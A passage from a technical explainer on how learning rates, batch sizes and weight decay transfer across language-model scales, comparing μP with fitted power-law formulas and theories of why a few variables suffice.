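Kosson and colleagues measured this in language models of the LLaMA design with up to a billion parameters. They start from an identity:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights.

The alignment ratio is the update's alignment with the layer's inputs divided by the weights' alignment with those inputs. At the start of training, the update's alignment is near 1 and the random weights' alignment is about 1/√n, where n is the width, so the ratio is about √n, or 16 at width 256 and 64 at width 4,096. For the outputs of both models to change at the same relative rate, the wider model's weights must change at a quarter of the relative rate of the narrower model's.

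In the actual runs, the ratio initially depended on width, as the theory predicts, but quickly fell to about 1 in both the narrow and the wide model. From then on, the right relative weight change was the same at every width, so the μP derivation gave the wrong answer for most of the run.

Batch size seems to be a large part of the reason. Each update averages the gradients of all B tokens in the batch. A token's own contribution to the update aligns fully with its input. In a layer with n inputs, each of the other B − 1 tokens contributes about √n times less, but their random sum grows as √B, so together they outweigh the token's own contribution when B is much larger than n. Kosson and colleagues used batches of 1,048,576 tokens and layers with at most 6,144 inputs, so by this estimate the other tokens' contribution is at least 13 times as large as the token's own. Early in training, the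 gradients of different tokens are strongly correlated, which keeps the alignment high. The infinite-width limit doesn't capture this batch-size effect because n is always larger than B there.

Kosson and colleagues argue that the learning rate transfers because of weight decay. In the usual software, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Suppose the updates to a weight are random and of size η. Each update adds about η² to the weight's mean square, and decay removes about 2ηλ times the mean square. The two balance when the mean square is η/(2λ), and each update is then a fraction √(2ηλ) of the weight's root-mean-square size. In the long run, the relative size of the updates therefore depends only on the product ηλ.

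When μP divides the learning rate η by 16, an engineer can leave the weight decay λ alone or multiply it by 16. If λ stays the same, the wide model's relative updates end up four times smaller, as the derivation prescribes. If the engineer multiplies λ by 16, the relative updates end up the same size at every width, which contradicts the derivation. Kosson and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens both ways, and the learning rate transferred well only when they raised λ. Four other groups had already found that μP works best with this second approach, known as independent weight decay, but had not noticed that it undoes the scaling μP is supposed to provide.

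On this account, the smaller learning rate helps only at the start, where it acts as an additional warmup. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing μP's scaling and changing the warmup instead. Ordinary linear warmups over 10 or 50 percent of the run gave poor transfer. Adding a second warmup factor that began at 1/16 and rose exponentially gave good transfer, although it could need some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. The extra warmup can therefore replace most but not quite all of the effect of μP's learning-rate rule in these models. ResNet image networks didn't need the extra warmup.

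Learning rates also transfer to some extent without weight decay, which seems to count against this explanation. Kosson and colleagues reply that the weights then keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate, so the relative updates again stop depending on the learning rate. The reply matters because many studies of μP used little or no weight decay.

### Sixteen versions between SP and μP

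Kalra and Barkeshli tested every combination of the four differences between SP and μP, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. They trained GPT-style models with each version at widths from 128 to 2,048, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each, and swept the learning rate and weight decay at every width.

They scored each version on three things: how well a simple formula fit the loss across learning rates and widths, whether an error in the learning rate mattered more or less as models grew, and how much worse the loss would be in the limit of large width than under the best version. SP did nearly as well as μP on the last two, but the formula's error was about three times as large for SP because training was unstable near the best learning rate.

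The embedding learning rate accounted for almost all of this. Holding it constant across widths in an otherwise unchanged SP setup removed the instabilities and matched μP's results on all three scores. The instabilities came back when the embedding learning rate in μP was made to fall as 1/n. Lowering it partway through a μP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2 nats, with larger increases for earlier switches.

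It is odd that training one layer too slowly makes a network unstable, and Kalra and Barkeshli don't have a full explanation. They found something similar in image networks, where training the first layer faster was enough to make SP match μP, and the initial variance of the last layer hardly mattered.

The attention rule is harder to interpret. Both adding it to SP and removing it from μP made transfer fragile, so its effect must depend on the other ingredients. All the attention heads had size 64, so dividing by d instead of √d changed the scores by the same factor of eight at every width. Each configuration used only one random seed, so some of these smaller effects may be noise.

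### Two explanations, two sets of experiments

One team credits weight decay and the other the embedding. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because each team held fixed what the other one varied:

| | Kosson and colleagues | Kalra and Barkeshli |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Hidden-layer learning-rate rule, type of weight decay, warmup | The four differences between SP and μP |
| Same in all main comparisons | Embedding learning rate that doesn't fall with width | Hidden-layer learning rate ∝ 1/n, with ηλ independent of width |
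| Largest models | About 1 billion parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |

Kalra and Barkeshli used the smaller hidden-layer learning rate and the independent weight decay that Kosson and colleagues consider essential in every version they trained, including plain SP, and every language model that Kosson and colleagues trained had the fast embedding. Both groups could be right, since an engineer may need a fast embedding for stable training and well-scaled weight decay for the hidden layers. We can't tell from either set of experiments which matters more, because that would require varying both in the same grid.

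They do disagree about how much weight decay matters. Kalra and Barkeshli found that their most stable versions transferred reliably without it, and that adding it did not fix the unstable ones. In runs of fixed length, weight decay made the loss more predictable but also higher.

In their compute-optimal runs, with 20 tokens per parameter, more weight decay made transfer less robust, probably because ηλ should not stay constant when wider models are trained for longer. Earlier work implies that it should fall as 1/n². The Apple rules imply the same scaling, because at a fixed batch size they make ηλ inversely proportional to the number of training tokens, which grows as n². In a preliminary test, Kalra and Barkeshli found that this scaling reduced the drift of the best learning rate but changed the shape of the loss curve around it, so they regard the question as open.

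### Settings that did not transfer

In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on a small Arabic corpus of 200 million tokens, repeated many times and mixed with fresh English text. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay on a model with 150 million parameters and width 512, then carried both settings to models of up to 1.43 billion parameters and width 2,048. For the largest model, μP lowered the hidden-layer learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0025 and raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4.

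They then repeated the whole grid search at each size, which few people have the compute to do. At 1.43 billion parameters, the best learning rate was about a third of the transferred one. The best single run at 600 million parameters had already used the lower rate. Yet the transferred settings raised the loss by only 0.5 percent, so the transfer would have looked successful to an engineer who checked only the final loss.

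This test didn't isolate the effect of width, because the largest model was also deeper than the smallest and trained for longer. The smallest had 6 layers and reached its best loss after about 14 billion tokens, while the largest had 16 layers and reached its best loss after about 97 billion. If the batch size stayed the same, the Apple rule for training length would lower the learning rate by a factor of √7, or about 2.6, which is close to the observed shift. This explanation is tentative because the rule comes from runs with a cosine schedule, and these runs kept the learning rate constant. The added depth may also have contributed.

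When the models trained on Arabic alone, the learning rate transferred but the weight decay did not. The best weight decay was three to ten times higher than the transferred value at every larger size, and using the transferred settings raised the loss by 3.1 percent at 1.43 billion parameters. Larger models memorize repeated text more readily, so they need more regularization. The μP derivation concerns the size of updates and does not account for overfitting.

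Poorly chosen settings also raised the loss more in larger models. In the bilingual runs, 20 of the 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay came within 10 percent of the best loss at 600 million parameters, but only 13 did at 1.43 billion.

Hou and colleagues pushed μP further than its inventors intended. They tuned the learning rate on CIFAR, a collection of tiny images, with a proxy of width 128 and 12 layers. They then used it for much larger models on ImageNet, a different and far bigger dataset, without adjusting for batch size. Yang and colleagues had tuned on the same data as the target and had cautioned that settings might not carry over to other datasets. Hou and colleagues' own method, which fixes the size of the weights and sets learning rates by a rule fitted on CIFAR, faced the same test. These are the accuracies in percent:

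| ImageNet model | μP | Hou and colleagues' rule | Ordinary model tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.2 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| ViT-B | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Swin-T | 79.4 | 79.4 | 80.4 |
| Swin-B | 79.9 | 82.2 | 82.5 |

On three of the four models, μP came within about one point of the tuned model, even though its settings came from another dataset. On Swin-B it fell 2.6 points short. One stage of Swin-B has 18 blocks, and Hou and colleagues think the learning rate was too high for a network that deep. This is plausible because the original μP theory covers only width. But they didn't test the explanation by adding a rule for depth, and each ImageNet result comes from one run. Their own rule also has no correction for depth, yet it worked well on Swin-B. In this test, at least, the rule fitted to measurements worked better than the one derived from theory.

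### How much of this is theory?

μP draws more on theory than any scaling law for loss does. Theory supplies its exponents of 1 and 2, which an engineer would otherwise have to fit. But there is no accepted explanation for why μP works over a whole training run, and in that sense it is theory-free and closer to the scaling laws than its origin suggests. The derivation explains why the first part of training looks alike at every width, but its central premise is false after that, and the recipe that works best departs from the theory. Engineers trust μP at large scale mainly because it has worked before.

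Durand was in a similar position with his propellers, since his scaling argument neglected viscosity and he relied on tests to show that he could neglect it. But he knew he was neglecting viscosity and how its effect changed with scale, whereas researchers have only recently measured how alignment behaves in large language models and don't agree on what compensates for its loss.

Without an agreed explanation of μP, an engineer who switches from AdamW to Muon cannot work out how the rule should change and has to sweep the learning rate at several widths. All the tests by Kosson, Kalra, Mlodozeniec, Jeha, Hou and their colleagues described above used μP with AdamW, but Apte (2026) notes in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* that developers have increasingly switched to Muon since 2025. Muon limits how far each update can stretch a layer's inputs. Kosson and colleagues suspect that the alignment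 of its updates is low and constant throughout training, in which case much of their account of μP would not apply.

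## Fitted formulas for the learning rate and batch size

An engineer can also do without μP and measure how the best learning rate changes with scale. She trains models of several sizes on several amounts of data, finds the best rate for each combination, and fits a formula to the results, usually

log η* = a·log D + b·log N + c.

Here η* is the best learning rate, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Without the logarithms, the formula is a power law in data size D and model size N, η* = e^c·D^a·N^b. There is no accepted derivation of a or b, so the formula is a fully theory-free map.

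### From sweeps to a line

Each point used in the fit requires its own sweep. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 billion tokens, each time with five learning rates a factor of two apart. They then added runs on either side of the best rate. For each amount of data, they fitted a parabola to the final loss as a function of the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the optimum, which can therefore fall between the rates they tried.

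To test extrapolation, they fitted a line to the best learning rates for a 50-million-parameter model at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens and extended it to 800 billion. The predicted rates were within about 15 percent of the measured optima. Reusing the best rate from 100 billion tokens at 800 billion would have given an error of more than 250 percent. The best rate also fell with more data when they used μP, which in its original form has no rule for training length.

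For models with at least 760 million parameters, their law for the optimal learning rate is η* ∝ N^(−0.23)·D^(−0.32), where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. They fitted it to three model sizes, and it predicted the optimal learning rates for a fourth, with 7 billion parameters, quite well. It doesn't hold for small models. At 50 million parameters, the optimal learning rates they list fall as about D^(−0.67).

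*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) gives a law in one variable, fitted to a model with 208 million parameters:

η* = 24.27·T^(−0.32),

where T is the number of training tokens. For 10.4 billion tokens, T^(−0.32) is about 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the best rate is 0.015. With 16 times as many tokens, the rate is multiplied by 16^(−0.32), or 0.41, which gives 0.006. Each doubling of the data lowers it by 20 percent. When the fit left out one amount of data at a time, it predicted the missing optimum with an average error of 1.5 percent, though this mostly tests interpolation.

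These rates are much higher than usual because the optimizer, MuonH, defines them differently. It keeps the size of each hidden weight matrix fixed and makes every update a fraction η of that size.

### Which exponents agree

Other groups have fitted exponents for both data and model size. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 models to get a formula they call Step Law. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, studied models of up to 1.7 billion parameters for a European project. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied mixture-of-experts models at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the law the company used for one of its coding models.

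| | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Batch size | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorck and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.32 | 0.5 million tokens | AdamW |
| Zhou and colleagues | −0.22 | −0.35 | 4 million tokens | AdamW |
| Poolside | −0.46 | −0.27 | 8 million tokens | Muon |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | −0.42 | +0.09 | Tuned with the rate | AdamW |
| Li and colleagues | −0.71 | +0.31 | Tuned with the rate | AdamW |

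The groups that fixed the batch size agree fairly well that the best learning rate falls as data increases, with an exponent of about 0.3. The two groups that tuned the batch size found that the best learning rate rises with data. These results are compatible because the best batch size grows with data, and larger batches allow higher learning rates.

Ajroldi and colleagues could check this on a single set of runs. At a fixed batch size, near the middle of their range, the best learning rate scaled as D^(−0.24) with the amount of data D and as N^(−0.53) with model size N. It also scaled as the batch size to the power 0.80. The best batch size grew as N^0.145·D^0.46. Substituting this batch size into the learning-rate relation gives exponents of −0.24 + 0.80 × 0.46 = +0.13 for data and −0.53 + 0.80 × 0.145 = −0.41 for model size. Their direct fit to the joint optimum gave +0.09 and −0.42.

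The same calculation explains most of the gap for Step Law, but only if the learning rate rises almost in proportion to the batch size. The learning-rate schedule may also contribute. Li and colleagues ended every run at a rate of 10⁻⁵, while many developers end at a tenth of the peak. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, ending at a tenth of the peak lowered the best peak rate, because runs with a high peak then also finished at a high rate. The lower peak would change the exponents only if the size of the effect varied with scale.

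The formulas differ much more on model size. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters lowers the best learning rate by a factor of 2.8 with Zhou and colleagues' exponent and 27 with Step Law's. The μP rule for hidden layers, 1/width, would imply an exponent of −½ if only width grows, or −⅓ if depth grows in proportion and has no effect of its own. The measured exponents lie on both sides of these values. The groups' recipes differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference matters. Poolside counts only the parameters active for each token, which is one possible explanation, but doing the same for Zhou and colleagues' models would change their exponent only to about −0.27.

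The constants transfer even less well than the exponents. Zhou and colleagues report a constant of 38.46. If N and D are plain counts, their formula gives a learning rate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for their 4-billion-parameter model at 120 billion tokens, but their table lists 5.55 × 10⁻⁴, so the formula presumably uses other units.

Li and colleagues compared several laws on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, which they had left out of their fit. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09 percent above the best of 120 runs, compared with 0.93 percent for the formula from Bjorck and colleagues. But the test used the Step Law recipe, and Bjorck and colleagues had fitted their formula for a smaller batch and a different schedule.

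Poolside extrapolated much further, from sweeps of up to 480 billion tokens to a model trained on more than 30 trillion. After a correction for batch size, the law gave a learning rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the company used 5 × 10⁻⁴ to be safe. The run produced a competitive model, but like the GPT-3 test of μP, it can't show that the rate was the best.

### Batch size

Step Law's formula sets the best batch size at 0.58·D^0.571 tokens, regardless of model size. This gives 1.1 million tokens for a run of 100 billion tokens and 15 million for a run of 10 trillion. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, also found that the best batch size depends on data and not on model size, but with an exponent of 0.383.

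Exponents like these are hard to pin down, as Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, found by refitting the Step Law runs. Leaving out the largest amount of data for each model changed the exponent to 0.468, which halves the recommended batch for 10 trillion tokens. Schaipp's alternative is to fit the loss itself, with separate terms for the batch size M and the number of steps K:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ.

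Since D = MK, the batch size that minimizes this loss grows as D^(γ/(β+γ)). The fit also uses runs with poor batch sizes, which a direct fit to the optima discards. It gave an exponent of 0.566 without the runs on the largest amounts of data, and 0.555 when Schaipp kept only two randomly chosen batch sizes per combination, or 28 percent of the runs. On that same 28 percent, the direct fit gave 0.210. However, the new formula estimated the irreducible loss E at about zero, which can't be right for text, so it is better for choosing a batch size than for separating the sources of loss.

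Engineers often want batches larger than the best one, because they can split a large batch across more chips and finish sooner. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that training with batch size B takes 1 + B/B_crit times the minimum data needed to reach a given loss, where B_crit is the critical batch size, at which a run needs twice the minimum. B_crit grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training data, so longer runs can use more chips efficiently.

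### Weight decay

*Power Lines* is mainly about weight decay. AdamW's final weights are approximately a weighted average of its updates, in which old updates fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is the weight decay. A run has D/B steps, so the averaging covers a fraction

τ = B/(ηλD)

of the run. If the best τ is known, the best weight decay follows from the other settings. For a 610-million-parameter model, the best τ stayed the same over a 32-fold range of batch sizes, so doubling the batch meant doubling λ. Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning η at six of eight batch sizes, though by 0.005 nats or less except with the two largest batches.

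Across models and datasets, the best τ was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of tokens per parameter. This law also held for runs that weren't used to fit it, including one with about a thousand times the compute of the smallest runs.

This result partly conflicts with the Apple rules for training length, which keep τ constant. If an engineer gives the same model four times as much data, the Apple rules divide ηλ by four, while the *Power Lines* formula divides it by two. The two agree if the model grows in proportion to the data, so the choice between them matters mostly for overtrained models.

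### A direct comparison with μP

Zhou and colleagues compared a fitted learning rate with μP on two mixture-of-experts models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. To get the fitted rate, they swept the learning rate on four models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on about 120 billion tokens, and extrapolated the losses to longer runs. For μP, they tuned the learning rate and initial weights on proxies with 2 billion parameters and transferred them using the Apple rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length.

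The fitted rate gave better scores than μP on English and Chinese exam questions at both model sizes. After another 100 billion tokens of training on higher-quality data, during which the learning rate was lowered, the smaller model scored 43.5 percent with the fitted rate and 42.2 percent with μP on the English test, MMLU. On the Chinese test, it scored 42.8 percent with the fitted rate and 40.6 percent with μP.

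Part of their explanation is that modern networks no longer have the problem that μP solves. Their models use QK-norm, which normalizes the lists of numbers that attention compares, and attention scores did not blow up with width in the standard parameterization. The growth reappeared when they left QK-norm out of the calculation. There was also no significant gain from setting separate learning rates for the embedding, the hidden layers, the last layer and the router that assigns tokens to experts.

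In this comparison, one carefully fitted learning rate beat one extended version of μP, but that doesn't show that μP's width rule failed. The 4-billion-parameter model was only 1.5 times as wide as its proxy and had the same depth, so the width rule required only a small adjustment. μP's worse result could equally have come from the rule for training length, the tuned initial weights or the extrapolation to 500 billion tokens. Each method also seems to have been run only once at each size.

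Other evidence suggests that the width rule works in such models. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes μP sweeps on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 5.6 billion parameters and one twice as wide with 20.7 billion. The two models had nearly the same best learning rate at each amount of data up to 100 billion tokens, and that rate fell slightly as the data increased.

### When the line bends

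All these fits depend on the line staying straight. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, using models of 22 to 707 million parameters trained with AdamW on 5 to 100 billion tokens. The best learning rate followed a straight line over short ranges but bent upward at larger scales. An engineer who extended the line from smaller runs would choose too low a rate.

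They measured the damage as extra compute, meaning how much longer the run would have to be to match the loss from the best rate. In one case, they predicted the rate for the largest model at 100 billion tokens from runs of the same model on 5 and 8 billion. These short runs take 13 percent of the target run's compute for each learning rate tried. A sweep of nine rates would thus take about 1.2 full runs, compared with nine for a sweep at full scale. The table also gives results for larger search budgets:

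| Search budget per learning rate, as a share of the target run | Extra compute, fitting the learning rate | Extra compute, fitting the effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The effective learning rate measures how far one step turns the weights. In most layers of a modern transformer, normalization cancels changes in the overall size of the weights, so only their direction matters. If w(t) is a layer's weights at step t, divided by their size, the effective learning rate is the length of w(t+1) − w(t). This is roughly the size of the update divided by the size of the weights.

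The effective rate's relation to the ordinary learning rate η changes during training. At first the weights have their initial size, so the effective rate is proportional to η. After about 1/(2ηλ) steps, the weights reach the balance between updates and weight decay that Kosson and colleagues described, and the effective rate becomes proportional to √η. To halve the effective rate, an engineer has to halve η in the first phase and quarter it in the second.

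With a weight decay of 0.1, the weights take about 5,000 steps to reach balance at η = 0.001 and about 330,000 at η = 0.000015, which is more than the 200,000 steps of the longest runs. Longer runs need lower effective rates. The best η therefore falls steeply with run length while it is high enough for the weights to reach balance quickly. It falls more slowly once it is so low that the weights spend much of the run out of balance, and this bends the line.

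The effective rate gave a straighter line because it removes this change in the relationship. Yang and colleagues tested the explanation with AdamH, an optimizer that keeps the size of the weights constant and so lets the engineer set the effective rate directly. In a 64-million-parameter model, the best rate under AdamH followed a nearly straight line. The experiments cover only models of up to 707 million parameters, one dataset and one family of architectures.

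Theory supplied a better variable here, much as dimensional analysis gave Durand v/(nd), but the slope still had to be measured. The choice of variable also matters when comparing exponents. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* suggests that 0.32 may be universal, because Bjorck and colleagues found the same value with AdamW. But MuonH's learning rate is already a relative step size. If AdamW's weights were in balance for most of a run, the match would be a coincidence, because an exponent of 0.32 for η would mean only 0.16 for the effective rate.

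### Is a fitted formula just another transfer rule?

Any fitted formula can be rewritten as a transfer rule. For example, η* ∝ D^(−0.32) means that an engineer who trains on κ times as many tokens divides the learning rate by κ^0.32. HyperP, the set of rules built around MuonH, uses the fitted exponent for data in this way and combines it with a derived factor of 1/√depth. A single sweep at 208 million parameters then sets the learning rate for every larger model. Conversely, μP's rule for hidden layers can be written as a formula, η* = c/width, in which only c has to be measured.

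Both approaches use formulas of the same form, but one derives the exponents and the other fits them to data. With a derived exponent, an engineer needs only one sweep on one small model. Fitting the exponent takes sweeps at several sizes. The engineer can avoid these by using someone else's fitted exponent, but this is risky because the fitted exponents for model size range from −0.22 to −0.71.

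Researchers can also learn from a derivation that turns out to be wrong. If the best learning rate drifts with width under μP, one of μP's premises must be false or incomplete, and researchers can look for it, as Kosson and colleagues did by measuring alignment. By contrast, when a fitted exponent changes with a new training recipe, an engineer can refit it without learning why it changed.

Many recipes now combine transfer rules with fitted formulas. For example, Bergsma and colleagues use μP to transfer the learning rate across widths and fitted formulas to set the batch size and weight decay.

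## Why a few variables were enough

Trying every combination of five values for each of two settings takes 5² = 25 runs. With ten settings, it takes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. At $200 to $400 per run, the price estimated earlier for training a 1-billion-parameter model, the search would cost about $2 billion to $4 billion. Changing one setting at a time would take only 41 runs, but it is guaranteed to find the best combination only if the settings don't interact, and the learning rate and batch size do interact.

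A language model has well over ten settings, yet the Chinchilla law predicts loss from just the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Engineers also often find good settings for a large model with a few small sweeps. These are separate successes, and most of the explanations researchers have proposed apply to only one of them.

### An average over many predictions

The loss is an average over many predictions. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured it on about 10 million tokens. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens are independent, the average has a standard error of 3/√10⁷, or about 0.001 nats, so the choice of test text adds almost no noise.

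Averaging can also smooth out real jumps in what a model learns. In the quantization model, a network learns separate skills and facts, and it either has each one or lacks it. It learns them in order of how often the text calls for them. The kth most common is useful for a fraction p_k of tokens, where p_k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and its loss is b without the skill and a with it. After n skills, the average loss is

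L = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …),

and the sum in brackets is roughly proportional to n^(−α).

Take α = 1, a = 2 and b = 3. Then p_k = 0.608/k², and the loss falls like this:

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss above the floor | Drop from learning one more skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 1.000 | 0.608 |
| 1 | 2.392 | 0.392 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 2.058 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 2.006 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

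The 101st skill abruptly lowers the loss from 3 nats to 2 on the tokens that need it, but the average loss falls by only 0.00006 nats, too little to notice. Going from 10 skills to 100 cuts the loss above the floor about tenfold, which matches a power law with an exponent of 1.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α. If a network must also see a skill used some minimum number of times to learn it, rarer skills need more text, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). In the example this is ½, so a network trained on four times as much text learns twice as many skills, which halves the loss above the floor.

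The quantization model gets a power law in the loss by assuming that skill frequencies follow a power law. Averaging over skills alone wouldn't produce a smooth one. If each skill were half as common as the one before, every new skill would remove half of the remaining excess loss, and the curve would be a staircase on logarithmic axes.

Michaud and colleagues built a task that satisfies their assumptions and used it to show that the mechanism can work. The task had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Small networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law.

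The evidence from language models is weaker. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, so most tokens would have to depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similar their gradients were in a 19-million-parameter model. Some groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.24. The expected exponent was −1.08, because the loss of six Pythia models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the measured −1.24 at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with a loss exponent anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. This range includes most of the values fitted to language models.

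The exponent of 0.083 is doubtful too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that adding an irreducible loss to the Pythia fit nearly doubles it.

The model also gets the data exponent wrong. It implies that loss always falls more slowly with data than with parameters. Given Besiroglu and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.35, it predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but their fit gave 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly objects that the model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

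There is some direct evidence that the average loss hides jumps in learning. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that didn't appear in the mean. This doesn't show that networks learn everything in jumps. The score on a single task averages over far fewer kinds of prediction than the overall loss does, which is one reason it can rise abruptly.

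### Rules for everything else

Barkeshli and colleagues define the loss in a scaling law as

L(N, D) = the minimum of L(N, D; ξ) over ξ,

where ξ stands for the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and all the other training settings. By this definition, only two variables are left because the engineer has already optimized the rest.

In practice, an engineer sweeps a few settings and adjusts the others by rule. Lavie and colleagues tabulate one such set of rules for AdamW, which covers twelve quantities, including the small constant that keeps AdamW from dividing by zero. The engineer tunes four base values on a small model, then calculates the settings for a larger model from those values and the ratios of the two models' widths and depths. Testing every combination of five levels takes 625 runs for four quantities, compared with about 244 million for twelve.

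The other variables still affect the result, as Kaplan and colleagues' fixed warmup did. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the model-size exponent in two-layer transformers was about 0.35 with standard parameterization and about 0.5 with μP. They call the result preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and passage length.

There is also a selection effect. Engineers abandon designs that become unstable as they grow, and add parts such as normalization that keep training stable. The recipes still in use are therefore the ones for which a few variables are enough. This makes the success of scaling laws less surprising, but it doesn't explain why any such recipe exists.

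### Loss is flat near the best settings

Every smooth curve is flat at its minimum. If x is the logarithm of the learning rate and x* is its best value, the loss near x* is about

L* + ½κ(x − x*)²,

where L* is the lowest loss and κ is the curvature. The penalty grows as the square of the error. Suppose a learning rate that is off by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.004 nats. A factor of four then costs 0.016 nats and a factor of √2 only 0.001. If the engineer tries learning rates a factor of two apart, one of them is always within √2 of the best. Ten settings with the same curvature and no interactions would cost at most 0.01 nats together, so a coarse grid is good enough.

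Some settings hardly matter. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) varied the constant that controls how long Adam averages squared gradients. In their small Llama-style models, the loss barely changed unless the constant was too low. They also trained GPT-2-style models of different widths with Muon. The best learning rate shifted with width, but the best rate for the narrowest model was still nearly optimal for the widest because the loss varied so little with the learning rate.

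With Muon on a different model and dataset, errors in the learning rate raised the loss more, and the transferred rate was noticeably worse at large widths. By calculus, the loss is flat close to the minimum, but engineers have to measure how wide the flat part is. It is often narrower above the best learning rate than below it, and Jeha and colleagues found that it shrank as models grew. Interactions between settings can also make it narrow in directions that a sweep of one setting doesn't reveal.

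Even a 1 percent higher loss can amount to wasting over 40 percent of the compute. Still, flatness is a good explanation of why approximate transfer rules work so well, though it doesn't explain why loss follows a power law.

### The best settings settle before the loss does

Flatness helps only if the settings from a small model are already close to the best ones for a large model. Ghosh and colleagues worked out how close they have to be. They compare a model of width n with an imaginary one of infinite width, after scaling the settings by a rule such as μP, and define three gaps:

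- The loss gap is the difference between the lowest losses of the two models.
- The hyperparameter gap is the distance between their best settings.
- The transfer penalty is the extra loss when the infinitely wide model uses the best settings for width n.

Transfer is called weak if the best settings approach a limit as the width n grows, and the loss of the infinitely wide model rises at least quadratically around that limit. This requirement is modest because the settings could approach the limit too slowly for a small model to help find it. Transfer is called fast if the extra loss from using a width-n model's best settings on the infinitely wide model shrinks faster than the gap in loss between the two models.

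Suppose that as width n grows, the loss gap falls as n^(−α) and the hyperparameter gap as n^(−β). These exponents are unrelated to those in the Chinchilla law. The penalty grows as the square of the hyperparameter gap, so it falls as n^(−2β). Transfer is fast when the penalty falls faster than the loss gap, which means 2β > α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, making the model 16 times as wide cuts both the loss gap and the penalty to a quarter. If β is 0.5 instead, the penalty falls to a sixteenth.

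Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, β > α/2 is also the exact condition under which tuning a small model and transferring the settings beats tuning at full size.

The number of hyperparameters, h, enters through the grid. Halving the spacing between grid points cuts the penalty for missing the best settings to a quarter. This takes twice as many runs with one hyperparameter but 2⁷ = 128 times as many with seven. If compute per run grows as the square of width, their theorem gives the remaining gap to the lowest possible loss, for a total compute budget F, as

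- F^(−2α/(hα+4)) for tuning at full size
- F^(−α/2) + F^(−2β/(hβ+2)) for tuning a small model and transferring.

With α = β = 0.5, a budget 10,000 times as large shrinks the gap by these factors:

| | One hyperparameter | Seven hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning at full size | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Tuning small and transferring | 10 | 5.3 |

So transfer helps more when there are more hyperparameters, but seven are still much harder to tune than one. Even if their best values didn't depend on width at all, for this value of α the grid would limit progress once there were more than eight hyperparameters. Besides fast transfer, engineers therefore need rules that tie hyperparameters together, or hyperparameters that hardly matter.

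### Splitting the fall in loss

Nobody can train an infinitely wide transformer, so Ghosh and colleagues could establish the rates only in simple cases. For a linear model built on random features, they proved that the loss gap shrinks at a rate of exactly 1/n and the hyperparameter gap shrinks at least that fast. The penalty therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n², which makes transfer fast.

They then trained four-layer Llama-style transformers with Adam and μP at widths from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate at width 128 was essentially optimal at every width, although the loss was still improving slowly as the width n grew, with the gap falling as about n^(−0.52).

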